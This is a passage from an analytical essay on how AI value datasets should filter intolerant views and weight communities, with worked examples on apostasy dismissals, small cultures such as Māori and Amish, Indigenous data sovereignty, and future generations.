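A human-rights test would exclude answers that call for violating someone's rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to change one's religion, so a yes to question 2 would fail the test. Gabriel cites scholars who find support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the agreement is incomplete. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the declaration, partly because it protects the freedom to change religion.

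Gabriel also describes a trade-off. Rights against harm have wide support but leave many questions open, including question 1. Rights to goods such as health care would give a system more guidance, but fewer people endorse them. The doctrine also mainly governs how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what it requires of a chatbot asked to draft a dismissal letter.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi faced a version of this problem. If the right policy is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, a sadist's pleasure in hurting people seems to count in favour of letting him do it. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded preferences arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another. Harsanyi still counted the sadist as a member of the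 moral community, but excluded the hostile part of his personality.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi also proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts. This would remove a yes to question 2 from someone who wrongly believed that people who leave the faith steal from their employers. It wouldn't remove every yes. Gabriel notes that Hume held that a fully informed person could still have any aim, including harming others. Excluding malice wouldn't remove every yes either, because a believer may bear the woman no ill will and sincerely hope that hardship will bring her back and save her soul.

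The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what people want for themselves, from external preferences, which concern what others should have or do. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued against counting external preferences because doing so gives some people extra weight. If people who never swim vote for a swimming pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers benefit from other people's esteem as well as from their own votes. A despised group loses out in the same way. By 1992, Harsanyi too wanted to exclude all external preferences when calculating social utility.

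This test excludes every answer to question 2, whether yes or no, because both are opinions about how to treat other people. It also excludes any answer to question 1 that isn't about the respondent's own life. Most moral judgements are external in this sense, so the test would remove nearly all the data from a value dataset. It makes more sense for Dworkin's original purpose, which was to decide which of its citizens' preferences a government may count when it adds them up.

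Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, use a looser definition suited to language models. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. All the reasonable answers to a request form its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all of these answers instead of choosing one, so on question 1 it would give the case for each side.

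On question 2, more than a quarter of the region and 40% of community A answered yes, which is surely a significant swath. Sorensen and colleagues allow for further restrictions from above, such as safety rules, and only such a restriction would keep the dismissals out. They also warn that a badly chosen window can produce false balance, in which a model presents a baseless view as a serious alternative.

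| Test | Yes to question 1 | Yes to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls's reasonableness | admitted | excluded, unless the person meant clergy |
| Human rights | admitted | excluded |
| Harsanyi's antisocial preferences | admitted | excluded if malicious |
| Dworkin's external preferences | excluded, unless about the respondent's own life | excluded |
| Support from much of the population | admitted | admitted, unless a rule from above excludes it |

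### Removing answers, people or actions

A developer who has chosen a test can apply it to the answers, to the people who gave them, or to what the model may do. Suppose the test rejects a yes to question 2.

Filtering answers means deleting those 266 answers and keeping everything else the same people said. Question 1 stays at 62.4% yes. On question 2, all 734 remaining answers are no, so the data show unanimous opposition even though more than a quarter of the people disagree. The filter can also miss the same attitude in other answers. Some of the 266 people may say that employers should be free to dismiss anyone they like, thinking of people who have left the faith, and the filter would keep that answer.

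Filtering people removes the 266 respondents entirely. A shrinks from 600 people to 360, B from 300 to 285, C from 90 to 81 and D from ten to eight. A's share of the weight falls from 60% to 49%. If the removed people otherwise resembled their neighbours, question 1 becomes

(360 × 80 + 285 × 30 + 81 × 50 + 8 × 90) / 734 = 57.4% yes

The developer wanted to exclude a view about apostasy and has also reduced support for looking after parents by five percentage points.

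The effect could be much larger, because people who favour the dismissals may well also hold traditional views of family duty. If all 266 had said yes to question 1, removing them would leave 358 yes answers among 734 people, or 48.8%, and the majority would reverse. If as many of them as possible had said no, the share of yes answers would rise to 68.5%. A developer should check how far the two views overlap before removing anyone.

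The effect of the filter also depends on the baseline. Among users, it lowers the figure for question 1 from 45.5% to 41.8%. Under equal weights for traditions, the figure falls only from 68.2% to 68.1%, because A keeps its third of the weight however many of its members the developer removes.

Filtering people by their views could remove most of a country's sample. Excluding everyone who said men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce would remove more than half of the Indian and Chinese respondents in Pew's survey. Reweighting could restore the two countries' shares, but a minority of respondents would then represent everyone in them. The filter would presumably also remove some women for accepting an inequality that harms them. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, warns that people with few opportunities may come to expect little.

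Filtering actions keeps all the data and restricts what the model does. The figures stay at 62.4% and 26.6%, and the model can report that about a quarter of the region supports the dismissals, but a rule forbids it to help carry them out. Developers can add such a rule to any trained model. But a model trained on thousands of comparisons favouring the dismissals may adopt that attitude and express it in situations the rule doesn't cover.

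In his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences", the political theorist Robert Goodin similarly distinguished filtering what goes into a collective decision from filtering what comes out. A bill of rights filters the output by forbidding the government to carry out persecution even if people vote for it. Goodin thought this insufficient, partly because counting other people's contempt for someone insults that person even if the contempt never prevails. His objection is strong when contributors have authority, because counting their contempt then gives it a share of the power. It is weaker when they supply evidence, because a researcher can count how many people hold a prejudice without giving the prejudice any influence over a decision.

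### Who decides what is reasonable

Baum considers excluding violently antisocial people, who might, for example, teach self-driving cars to drive dangerously. Some democracies already deny convicted criminals the vote. But he points out that a designer would have to define who is antisocial, and cites the French philosopher Michel Foucault on how much ideas of madness have changed. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a developer who excluded the mentally ill from a dataset in 1960 would have excluded gay people, with the support of medical opinion.

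Majorities have also considered reformers unreasonable. Many Americans in the 1830s regarded abolitionists, then a small minority, as dangerous fanatics, while large parts of the population accepted slavery. A test based on popular support would have admitted the slaveholders' view and might well have excluded the abolitionists'.

Rawls's test does better because it concerns a view's content, not its popularity, but it faces a related objection. In 1858, Senator Stephen Douglas argued that national politics should stay neutral on whether slavery was wrong. In a review of Rawls's 1993 book *Political Liberalism*, Sandel asks how someone who sets deeper moral views aside can oppose slavery and avoid Douglas's position. One answer is that Douglas was wrong to seek peace on any terms, since a fair agreement has to treat everyone as free and equal. That seems right, but only because the test already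 requires equal treatment. The people who apply the test may also share the blind spots of their time. For example, many nineteenth-century liberals believed in equal citizenship but didn't think it extended to women.

The test may also turn one culture's liberalism into a standard for everyone. Quong accepts part of this charge. In an interview with Marshall, published as *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he says that his project assumes fairly liberal premises and doesn't try to justify them to people who reject them. In his view, laws need to be justifiable only to reasonable people. He argues that any such theory must leave out some real people's views, because some are repugnant and others come from self-interest. He therefore thinks it is better to state the moral premises openly.

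A headcount also has a moral premise. Giving every person the same weight assumes that people are equals, which defenders of caste deny. Developers therefore take sides with either baseline, though they do so on far more questions with the reasonable-views baseline. A developer who uses it should at least say that the data represent views compatible with equal citizenship rather than the views of humanity.

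Quong's argument supports filtering people less than it seems to. His reasonable people are the imagined citizens of an ideal liberal society, so nobody can survey them. A panel of real people who pass the test would be a different group, and might be unusually educated or well off. Quong also told Marshall that unreasonable people have the same rights as other citizens. He thinks neo-Nazis have no protected right to march against other people's equal standing, but he is wary of letting the state stop them because governments can abuse that power. Unreasonable citizens presumably still have a vote. If contributors decide on the public's behalf, excluding unreasonable people from the dataset takes away something close to a vote, which Quong's argument doesn't justify. If contributors only supply evidence, excluding unreasonable people takes away none of their rights but leaves the developer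 with less information.

Quong's critics doubt that this position is stable. *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason* (Van Schoelandt, 2014) discusses the objection that if a state must justify coercion to all its citizens, it can't legitimately stop deeply illiberal people from violating others' rights. *Political liberalism and the preventive containment of unreasonable beliefs and behavior* (2015) raises worries about Quong's case for containing unreasonable views before they do harm.

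Badano and Nuti accept that under any government some people will have to obey rules they find unacceptable. They think excluding the unreasonable follows from an ideal that is attractive in itself, a society acceptable to everyone who cares whether its rules are acceptable to others. They reject the defences of other Rawlsians, who try to justify the exclusion to the unreasonable themselves or argue that friendship among citizens requires it. Their own defence is candid, but it gives an excluded person no reason to agree.

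But they are cautious about applying it. They would use schools to discourage illiberal views at any time, and call on citizens, political parties and cities to resist such views when democracy weakens. They reserve legal repression for real threats to democratic institutions. A developer could be similarly cautious, preferring to restrict the model's actions rather than delete answers, and to delete answers rather than remove people.

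Other critics say Rawls asks too much of oppressed people, since he expects citizens to argue civilly, in terms that others can accept. Badano and Nuti reply that severe injustice can free its victims from this duty and that disruption, or even violence, can be reasonable, but that no one is excused for rejecting the equality of others. A filter should therefore select answers by what people demand and ignore their tone. If a woman who lost her job for leaving the faith answers question 2 with a furious no, software that screens out angry language would remove her answer while keeping a polite yes.

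### Recording a view, explaining it and acting on it

Developers can resolve some of the dispute by distinguishing the ways a model may use an intolerant view. For example, a historian or an official may need to know how many people in the region favour the dismissals. An accurate answer requires the full data and harms nobody.

Explaining the view requires more than the figure. Suppose a woman who has left the faith asks a chatbot why her uncle wants her dismissed from her job. A model with no record of how people like him think would probably give her a caricature. Harsanyi, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, suggests that to understand another culture's values, we should give them a sympathetic hearing and be willing to revise our own. Harsanyi adds that sympathy shouldn't hide a view's limitations. The chatbot might tell the woman that her uncle could fear for the family's standing,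 which would help her decide whether to talk to him. It might also tell her that he has no right to have her dismissed.

Acting on the view is different. If an employer asks for help finding out which of his staff have stopped attending worship so that he can dismiss them, the model should refuse, however many people in the region would support him. The staff, like the women the manager in OpenAI's CoVal dataset wanted to avoid hiring, have no part in the conversation.

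The line between explaining a view and acting on it is not always clear. A moving essay on why people who leave the faith deserve to lose their jobs can help a student understand that view, but it becomes propaganda when somebody posts it a thousand times. It is also unclear whether a chatbot should argue with a user who favours such dismissals. Badano and Nuti think that when liberal democracy is weakening, reasonable citizens should try to change the minds of unreasonable people they know. But a company whose product talks to millions of people does not know them personally, and it would exert pressure on a scale that no citizen could.

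These differences suggest filtering each kind of value data differently. Survey answers that help a model describe opinion can include every view. Demonstrations and response comparisons teach a model how to behave, so there is a much stronger case for removing examples in which the model helps someone punish an apostate.

### Question 2 without a filter

If a developer uses one of the other baselines without a filter, the system's response to the dismissals depends on how much support they have. Support is below half under all three baselines, so a system that follows the majority opposes them in each case. A system that reproduces the proportions would endorse them in about 27% of its replies under a headcount. Sorensen and colleagues use the term distributional pluralism for a model that gives each answer as often as the population does. They recognise that such a model repeats harmful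 opinions if those opinions are common, and suggest that a window of reasonable answers might reduce the problem.

The majority can also change. The next table shows total support for the dismissals if more people in A came to favour them and nobody else changed their mind.

| Baseline | 40% of A agrees | 80% of A agrees | All of A agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the region | 26.6% | 50.6% | 62.6% |
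| Users | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.5% |
| Traditions counted equally | 22.1% | 35.4% | 42.1% |

Under a headcount, the dismissals have majority support once more than 79% of A agrees. A system that follows the majority would then recommend them to everyone, including people in B, where 95% oppose them. Under the other two baselines, support never reaches a majority in this example, but only because A has few users and is one of three traditions.

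As long as only a minority holds the view, majority rule keeps it out of the model's advice without anyone having to judge it. Majority rule would also have kept out the abolitionists' view when they were a minority.

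## How each baseline treats small cultures

A small culture is a community with its own values that makes up too small a share of the population for a proportional sample to describe it. In the invented region, this is community D, with ten people out of 1,000. A value dataset can harm a small culture by including too few of its members to show what they think, which more interviews would fix. It can also record their views accurately but give them so little weight that the model would turn out the same without them, which more interviews would not fix.

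### Ten people out of a thousand

Suppose the region is a thousand times larger, with the same proportions, so that D has 10,000 members, and a developer interviews a panel of 1,000. If a share p of a community would answer yes, and the panel includes n of its members chosen at random, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

On question 1, about supporting parents when it means giving up a career, p is 0.9 in D. A panel that follows population shares includes 10 people from D, which gives a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. A panel that matches the system's users includes 12 or 13, with a margin of about 17 points. If each of the three traditions gets a third of the panel, 333 people come from D and the margin drops to about 3 points.

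The formula is rough for so few people (90 plus 19 is more than 100), but the exact probabilities also show large sampling errors. About 35% of panels with ten people from D would show unanimous support, and 7% would show support of 70% or less.

Some real peoples are a far smaller share of the world than D is of its region. Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026) gives an estimate of 932,300 Māori in New Zealand in June 2025, or 17.5% of the country. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a world population of 8.2 billion, which makes them about 0.011% of humanity. Roughly eight out of nine world panels of 1,000 would include no Māori, and a developer would need a panel of about 880,000 to expect 100. Companies' published usage figures wouldn't show how many users are Māori. Weighting 20 traditions equally would give Māori 50 places in a panel of 1,000,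 provided their tradition was on the list.

Sampling a small culture separately shows disagreements within it that larger panels miss. Te Ao Māori News' *Whakaata Māori poll* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Māori voters with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Overall, 17% thought the government was doing a good job, compared with 33% in Auckland and 4% in rural areas. The poll measured political opinions rather than values, but there's little reason to expect Māori to agree more about duties to parents than about the government. A world panel drawn in proportion to population would need nearly nine million people to include as many Māori as this poll did.

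### Oversampling and its price

Suppose a developer oversamples D by splitting the panel of 1,000 equally among the three traditions. To estimate the result for the whole region, the developer weights each answer from A by 1.8, each answer from the tradition B and C share by 1.17, and each answer from D by 0.03.

Unequal weights make a sample less precise, because the result leans on fewer people. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise:

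n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each respondent. In this panel the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,537, so for estimating the regional figure the panel is worth about 651 people. (The formula assumes that opinions vary about as much in one group as in another.)

On question 1, losing the equivalent of 349 people widens the region's margin only slightly, to 3.3 points from 2.7 in a panel that samples each tradition in proportion. D's margin falls from 19 points to 3. A smaller boost for D reduces the precision of the regional figure even less. With 100 people from D and the other 900 places allotted by population, the panel is equivalent to 917 people for the regional figure, and D's margin is about 6 points.

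Raising a group's weight loses much more statistical precision if the developer doesn't also interview more of its members. If the panel includes only ten people from D and the developer weights their answers up until D has a third of the total weight, the whole panel's effective sample size is about 86 by Kish's formula. A model trained on that data might well learn the quirks of those ten people as if they were a tradition.

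After the reweighting, D's 333 answers together have 1% of the weight, the same as ten answers would have had. If everyone in D switched from no to yes, the regional figure would rise by one point. If every Māori did the same, the world's figure would rise by about a hundredth of a point. Ordinary preference training, which favours the more popular reply, could erase even that small rise. The developer can still use the extra interviews by keeping the unweighted answers to teach the model what people in D believe, so that it can answer when somebody asks.

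### Weights between a headcount and equality

To reduce the second harm, a developer has to give small cultures more weight than their share of the population. One way is to guarantee a minimum. If every community must get at least 5%, D gets 5% and the others divide the rest by population. Another is a degressive rule, under which weight rises more slowly than population. The European Parliament roughly follows such a rule. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has six, so a Maltese resident has about nine times the weight of a German one.

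| Rule | D's weight | Yes to question 1 | Yes to question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1% | 62.4% | 26.6% |
| Minimum of 5% for each community | 5% | 63.5% | 26.3% |
| Square root of each community's population | 5.8% | 59.5% | 22.5% |
| Equal weight for each tradition | 33.3% | 68.2% | 22.1% |

The British scientist Lionel Penrose developed the square-root rule in 1946 for international assemblies. Under this rule, a representative's power should rise with the square root of the community's population. Suppose each community votes yes or no, and its representative then casts the community's whole weight for the winning side. One member's vote changes the assembly's decision only if the others in her community are tied and her representative's vote decides the assembly. If all N members vote as though tossing fair coins, the chance that she breaks a tie is about √(2/(πN)), which is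 3.3% in A, with its 600 people, and about 25% in D, with ten. A member of D is nearly eight times as likely to decide her community's vote. To give members of both communities equal influence, A's representative should therefore have nearly eight times the power of D's, although A has 60 times the people.

The square roots of 600, 300, 90 and 10 give A 45.0% of the weight, B 31.8%, C 17.4% and D 5.8%. On question 1 the result is

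0.450 × 80 + 0.318 × 30 + 0.174 × 50 + 0.058 × 90 = 59.5% yes

The figure for supporting parents is lower than under a headcount, even though D strongly favours this and has almost six times its headcount weight. The figure is lower because A, which also favours supporting parents, has lost 15 points of weight.

Critics usually attack Penrose's assumption that people vote like independent coin tosses. Neighbours influence one another, and whole communities lean one way. In 2004 the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues compared the theory with real elections and found that votes in large electorates aren't nearly as close as coin tosses would make them. The chance that one vote breaks a tie is then closer to proportional to 1/N than to 1/√N, so the argument favours weights close to population shares.

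A community's weight also differs from its power to change the result. With the four square-root weights and simple majority rule, D can turn a losing side into a winning one in as many combinations as B can, although B has 30 times as many people. A and D together have 50.8% of the weight, enough to outvote B and C. The mismatch between weight and power tends to shrink as the number of communities grows, so it would matter less in a dataset with 200 of them.

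A more basic difficulty with value data is that Penrose was correcting for bloc voting, and a dataset doesn't need blocs. If the developer records the proportion of people in D who give each answer, every member's answer counts directly toward the total, whatever the majority in D thinks. Equal influence then requires equal weight for each person. The 59.5% above comes from applying weights designed for bloc votes to proportions, which Penrose's argument doesn't support. A developer may still prefer the square root, but should defend it as a compromise.

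In New Zealand, voters of Māori descent can register on a separate roll that elects its own members of Parliament. RNZ's *Highest Māori electorate turnout since MMP began* (2026) reports 331,576 people on that roll, about 55% of Māori voters. The separate roll guarantees that some members answer to Māori voters, and it doesn't give each vote extra weight because the number of Māori seats depends on the number of people the roll represents. A developer could similarly reserve places for a small culture among the people who write the questions and check the translations, without changing the weight given to that culture's answers.

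Extra weight is easiest to defend on questions that mainly concern the small culture. For example, D's members have a strong claim to a say in whether a chatbot should recite their funeral prayers to anyone who asks, and giving them 1% or 5.8% of the weight on that question is far too little.

### Cultures inside a national sample

All these rules require knowing which respondents belong to the small culture. National samples often don't record that membership, or don't use it. PLURAL's 100 respondents from New Zealand, for example, match the country only on sex, age and education. Agarwal and colleagues chose those traits because together they explained much more of the variation in people's values than sex and age alone, without dividing the sample into cells too small to fill.

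Judging a group by how much of the variation in answers it explains is sensible for describing a country, but it will nearly always miss small cultures. Suppose a group makes up 0.3% of a country and all its members say yes to a question that splits everyone else evenly. Group membership explains only about 0.3% of the variation in answers, however much the question matters to the group's members.

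If the 100 New Zealanders were drawn at random, about 17 would be Māori, or somewhat fewer because the survey interviews adults and the Māori population is younger than the rest. With 17 people, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 24 percentage points. The release also includes 100 people from Sweden, probably none of them Sámi, since the Sámi make up perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 of the country's more than ten million people. The questions in the original surveys are also translated into widely spoken languages, which leaves out people who speak only a smaller one.

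A benchmark for one country can also leave out smaller cultures. *LKValues* (2026) tests whether models know the values of Sri Lankan society, with questions in English and Sinhala. It reports no results in Tamil, the first language of roughly a quarter of Sri Lankans. The language of the questions matters, since one model scored 71% in English and 29% in Sinhala. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (Johnson, Reddick and Smith, 2025) argues that a national benchmark is the wrong goal for a country as varied as the United States. It proposes a benchmark of Black Americans' values, built by the same process as an existing benchmark of South Korean values.

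Grouping small cultures together hides them in another way. The world has more than 476 million Indigenous people in thousands of communities, according to an article in *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026). A world panel of 1,000 would include about 58 Indigenous people, enough to report as a separate group. But few of them would be likely to share a culture, except those from the largest ones, and the average of their answers would not describe any of them.

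### Descriptions by outsiders

A model with little data from a culture still answers questions about it, using what outsiders have written. The *UN Chronicle* article gives the example of image generators that show feathered headpieces and beadwork when asked to depict Indigenous people. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical Romanian boy who asks an AI for a role model and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, on the grounds that he was historically important. Other researchers have measured the problem.

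*TALES* (2025) checked stories written by language models for cultural and factual mistakes. Misrepresentations rose by 56% in languages with a moderate amount of training text and quadrupled in languages with little. They were also more common in stories about smaller places. *ELR-1000* (2025) collected recipes from speakers of ten endangered Indian languages. When models translated the recipes, they left out the mortar and pestle, turned star fruit into bamboo shoot, and added chopping boards, which Indigenous cooks there almost never use. Background information about the culture improved the translations, but at least one model kept adding the chopping board.

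A wrong kitchen tool is a minor error, and these results don't measure moral misrepresentation. But they suggest that a model fills gaps with whatever is most common elsewhere. If it does that with duties to parents or the treatment of the dead, an outsider reading the reply may see nothing wrong. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project to design auditing tools with teachers in Hawaiʻi, argues that auditors often miss harms they lack the experience to recognise, and that standard measures of bias may leave out what the community itself counts as bias.

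### The right to refuse

Some communities don't want to supply the additional data that has so far looked like the remedy. Outsiders have long studied Indigenous peoples, often without their consent and with little benefit to them. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes researchers who treated languages as raw material, asking speakers for intensive work and giving them little money, credit or control over the resulting models.

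Indigenous groups have responded with their own rules, generally known as data sovereignty. The CARE principles stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. First Nations in Canada use OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Māori licences based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, treat whoever holds the data as its guardian rather than its owner. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) describes how such rules could apply to an AI project. The community would write the annotation guidelines and decide what counts as an acceptable response before anyone turned these into labels. It could later withdraw its recordings, and it might prefer that a system not recognise or record certain speech, for reasons of privacy, protocol or resistance to surveillance. The *UN Chronicle* article also argues that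 some knowledge should never be digitised.

Greater weight gives a small culture bargaining power as well as influence, because its refusal to take part changes the results more. None of the four baselines readily accommodates a refusal. If D declines, its weight passes to the other communities. Under a headcount, the figure for question 1 then moves from 62.4% to 62.1%, which the developer can ignore. With traditions counted equally, it moves from 68.2% to 57.3%, so the developer has good reason to go back and ask what D would want in return for taking part.

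It seems better for the developer to leave the gap and state it than to fill it by having a language model play the part of D's members. That would defeat the purpose of the refusal and probably reproduce the errors that outsiders make.

Members of a community may also disagree about whether to refuse. Survey researchers normally ask each person for consent, while data sovereignty gives the people as a whole a say. If D's elders refuse and a young woman who disagrees with them wants to answer, the developer must overrule either her or them. She surely has the right to share her own opinions, but she may not have the right to share a ceremony she describes. Withdrawal also has practical limits, because deleting D's answers from a dataset doesn't remove their effect from models already trained on it.

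### A share in the common model or a model of one's own

Many communities that control their own data have used it for language technology. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, built speech tools from its own recordings, and its leader, Peter-Lucas Jones, says in the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* that "each community must maintain control of its data". Members of First Nations lead a similar project at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. In late 2024, the Cherokee Nation convened a task force on AI and data sovereignty, which wrote a report based on Cherokee community values, according to UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025).

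These projects produced speech technology and policy, and none of them asked people to judge how a chatbot should behave. The benchmark that Johnson and colleagues propose would come closer, but it is still a plan. It also focuses on Black Americans, a group of more than 40 million people that is small only in comparison with the rest of the United States.

Training a model for one community no longer takes a large laboratory. Each of PLURAL's national copies was trained on a single specialised chip, using 17,000 to 19,000 comparisons based on 100 respondents. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) uses no annotators. It infers a community's preferences from the kinds of contribution its members already accept, for instance in an online forum. This suits groups too small to fill a panel, but the method also copies harmful norms, and people can corrupt it by coordinating their votes,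 which would take only a handful of them in a forum with 50 active members. An outsider could also use it on a community without its consent.

A model built for a community may still reflect another culture's values or benefit the company that sells it. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work that found regional models, such as those for Hindi or Arabic, to be "fluent but foreign", with local grammar but American values. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds that companies sell multilingual models as "sovereign" and promise to preserve cultures, while still benefiting from the annotators' labour. The Indigenous Data Alliance's *It’s Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026), a webinar for Indigenous communities, instead recommends small models that run offline on data the community controls.

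Such a model is better for matters within the culture, such as teaching the language, preparing a ceremony or advising a member who wants to follow custom. It can hold knowledge that the community would never give to a company. But it doesn't change what the common model tells everyone else. A teacher with one pupil from D will consult the common model, as will a caseworker deciding whether grandparents from D may foster a child. D's own teenagers will also use it if it is better at helping with homework. For the teacher and the caseworker, an accurate account of D matters more than D's weight in the training objective, and 100 good interviews might be enough to provide one. The weight matters when the common model applies one default to everybody, including members of D.

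A community with its own model may also lose influence over the shared one. If D's five users switch to their own model, a developer that matches its data to its user base will give D no weight. The same happens to minorities who leave because the system serves them badly.

### When a filter removes everyone

Admitting only reasonable views puts small cultures at particular risk, because a close-knit community may be nearly unanimous on the point that the filter rejects. The Amish, a Christian community of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, generally end formal schooling after the eighth grade, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1972. A developer who removed every respondent opposed to equal education for all children might remove almost all Amish respondents. Rawls set a lower requirement, that children in such sects learn their rights as citizens and be able to support themselves.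 Whether the Amish stay in the dataset therefore depends on how strictly the developer defines "reasonable".

Nobody could tell from national totals that the Amish had been removed from the reference population. They are about 0.1% of Americans, so removing them can't change a national figure by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Removing a large group would at least show up in the results and start an argument.

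Chance adds to the danger when the sample is small. If 80% of D held a view that the filter rejects, a panel of ten people from D would have two left on average after filtering, and about one panel in nine would have nobody left. If traditions count equally and two people remain, those two hold a third of the total weight even though they disagree with most of their community.

A developer can reduce these risks by counting the proposed removals for each community before deleting anything, and by asking some members of each community whether the filter's interpretation of the rejected answers is correct. It also helps to delete individual answers rather than everything a person said. An Amish woman's opinion on schooling might be removed, but her opinions on caring for old parents, which may be the most important ones for a model to learn, would stay.

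## How each baseline treats future users

A value dataset records people's answers at the time they were asked. The resulting model also serves people who open an account later, people who have since changed their minds, and, if it lasts long enough, people who weren't yet born. New users and births change the weights in the formula. Changes of mind affect p_g, the share of a community that says yes, which is much harder to forecast than the weights.

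### People who haven't started yet

The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that about 2 billion people are still offline, and that the share of the world using the internet rose from 74% to 76% in a year. People still offline are more likely than those already online to live in low-income countries or in the countryside. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026), which summarises the agency's figures, puts internet use at 93% in high-income countries compared with 32% in low-income ones, and at 82% in towns compared with 63% in the countryside. TV Technology's *ITU*, an article on the previous year's edition, gives 23% for low-income countries. The gap between high-income and low-income countries seems to be closing fast, but the agency has since revised its 2025 total, so part of the rise may come from better estimates.

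AI use is spreading in the same direction. According to OpenAI's summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But fast growth from a low base can still leave a widening gap. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the global South, and that the difference had grown since the first half of the year.

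Suppose A's users in the invented region rise from 100 to 400 and nothing else changes. There are now 700 users, and the user baseline gives

(320 + 75 + 22.5 + 4.5) / 700 = 60.3% yes

on question 1, about supporting parents, up from 45.5%. On question 2, about dismissing people who leave the faith, it goes from 14.5% to 25.4%. The majority on question 1 reverses as soon as A has more than 160 users, early in the growth. The headcount stays at 62.4% throughout because it included A's people before they signed up. For a product that everyone will eventually use, a headcount therefore doubles as a forecast of the user base.

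The figure of 60.3% is based on the assumption that A's newcomers think like its early users. Suppose instead that 60% of A's first 100 users and 84% of its other 500 people say yes to question 1, which still makes 80% for A as a whole. A developer who foresaw A's growth perfectly but only gave the early users' answers more weight would predict 48.9%, while the true figure once 300 of the others have joined is 59.1%. To avoid this error, the developer has to interview people in A who don't use the system, and online recruitment won't find many of them.

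### Population shares in 2050 and 2100

The United Nations last updated its population projections in 2024. It expects Africa to grow from 1.6 to 2.5 billion people by 2050, when one person in four will be African, according to GZERO Media's *Africa's fountain of youth*. ONE Data puts Africa's share of the world population at 19% today and nearly 38% in 2100. The Pew Charitable Trusts summarise United Nations projections for 2100 in which China's population falls to 633 million, India's declines to 1.5 billion after peaking at 1.7 billion, and the world's is 10.2 billion.

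| Places in a world panel of 1,000 | Today | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 190 | 250 | 380 |
| China | about 170 | | 62 |
| India | about 180 | | 147 |

The 2050 figures are fairly firm, since everyone who will be over 24 by then is already alive. The 2100 figures depend on how many children will be born to people who aren't alive yet.

These projections supply only weights. A developer who gives today's Africans 38% of the weight is using them as stand-ins for their grandchildren, who may disagree with them. A chatbot also probably doesn't need weights for 2100. Companies replace their models every year or so, and the people of 2100 will use systems trained on other data. Today's data can still affect them through the effects of today's systems on the world they inherit, and through any values that carry over from today's models to later ones.

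### Standing before birth

Baum argues that designers must give future generations standing at the outset or expect the system to neglect them. Leaving children out may do limited harm, because their parents have standing and care about them. It could still shift some results, since Baum notes that young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people. Distant generations have no such advocates, and people tend to discount the future. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 thought it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members.

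People who don't exist yet can't campaign to be included, as women without the vote could by marching and persuading the men who had it. The founders' choice therefore matters more for them than for anyone else. If Baum's self-driving car learns only from living people, it may leave later generations with its pollution.

He treats how anyone could learn future people's values as a separate question of measurement. Future people can't fill in a questionnaire, but he thinks this has no bearing on whether they should count.

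The separation is sound, but both questions affect the result when the developer adds up the answers. Baum warns that future people could vastly outnumber present ones, since the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. If the developer of the region's system counts only the next ten generations, each of 1,000 people, the living have one eleventh of the weight, about 9%. Whoever fills in the answers for the unborn has the other 91%, so giving future people equal standing would in practice let that person decide.

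A developer can avoid this problem by distinguishing people's interests from their moral opinions. Nobody knows how future people will answer question 1, but they will need breathable air whatever they believe, and a rule against ruining it protects them without anyone guessing their votes. Baum observes that counting future people in a vote may lead a system to the same decisions as a fixed principle that counts their welfare. For value data, the fixed principle looks much safer.

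### Whose volition is extrapolated

Coherent extrapolated volition is a plan for a superintelligent AI to follow the wishes people would have if they were wiser. It is the best-known attempt to keep today's moral errors from binding future generations. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted the AI to act only where these wishes agree, to leave options open where humanity's course is still unpredictable, and to require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

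Coherent Extrapolated Volition would extrapolate the wishes of only "humanity's billions as they exist today", which excludes the unborn. Yudkowsky thinks the lives of future people, possibly trillions or more, outweigh those of the six billion then living. But he thinks some of the key decisions rightfully belong to the living, from whom the future will grow. Future people count as far as the living, on reflection, would care about them, and the living could also vote to include others.

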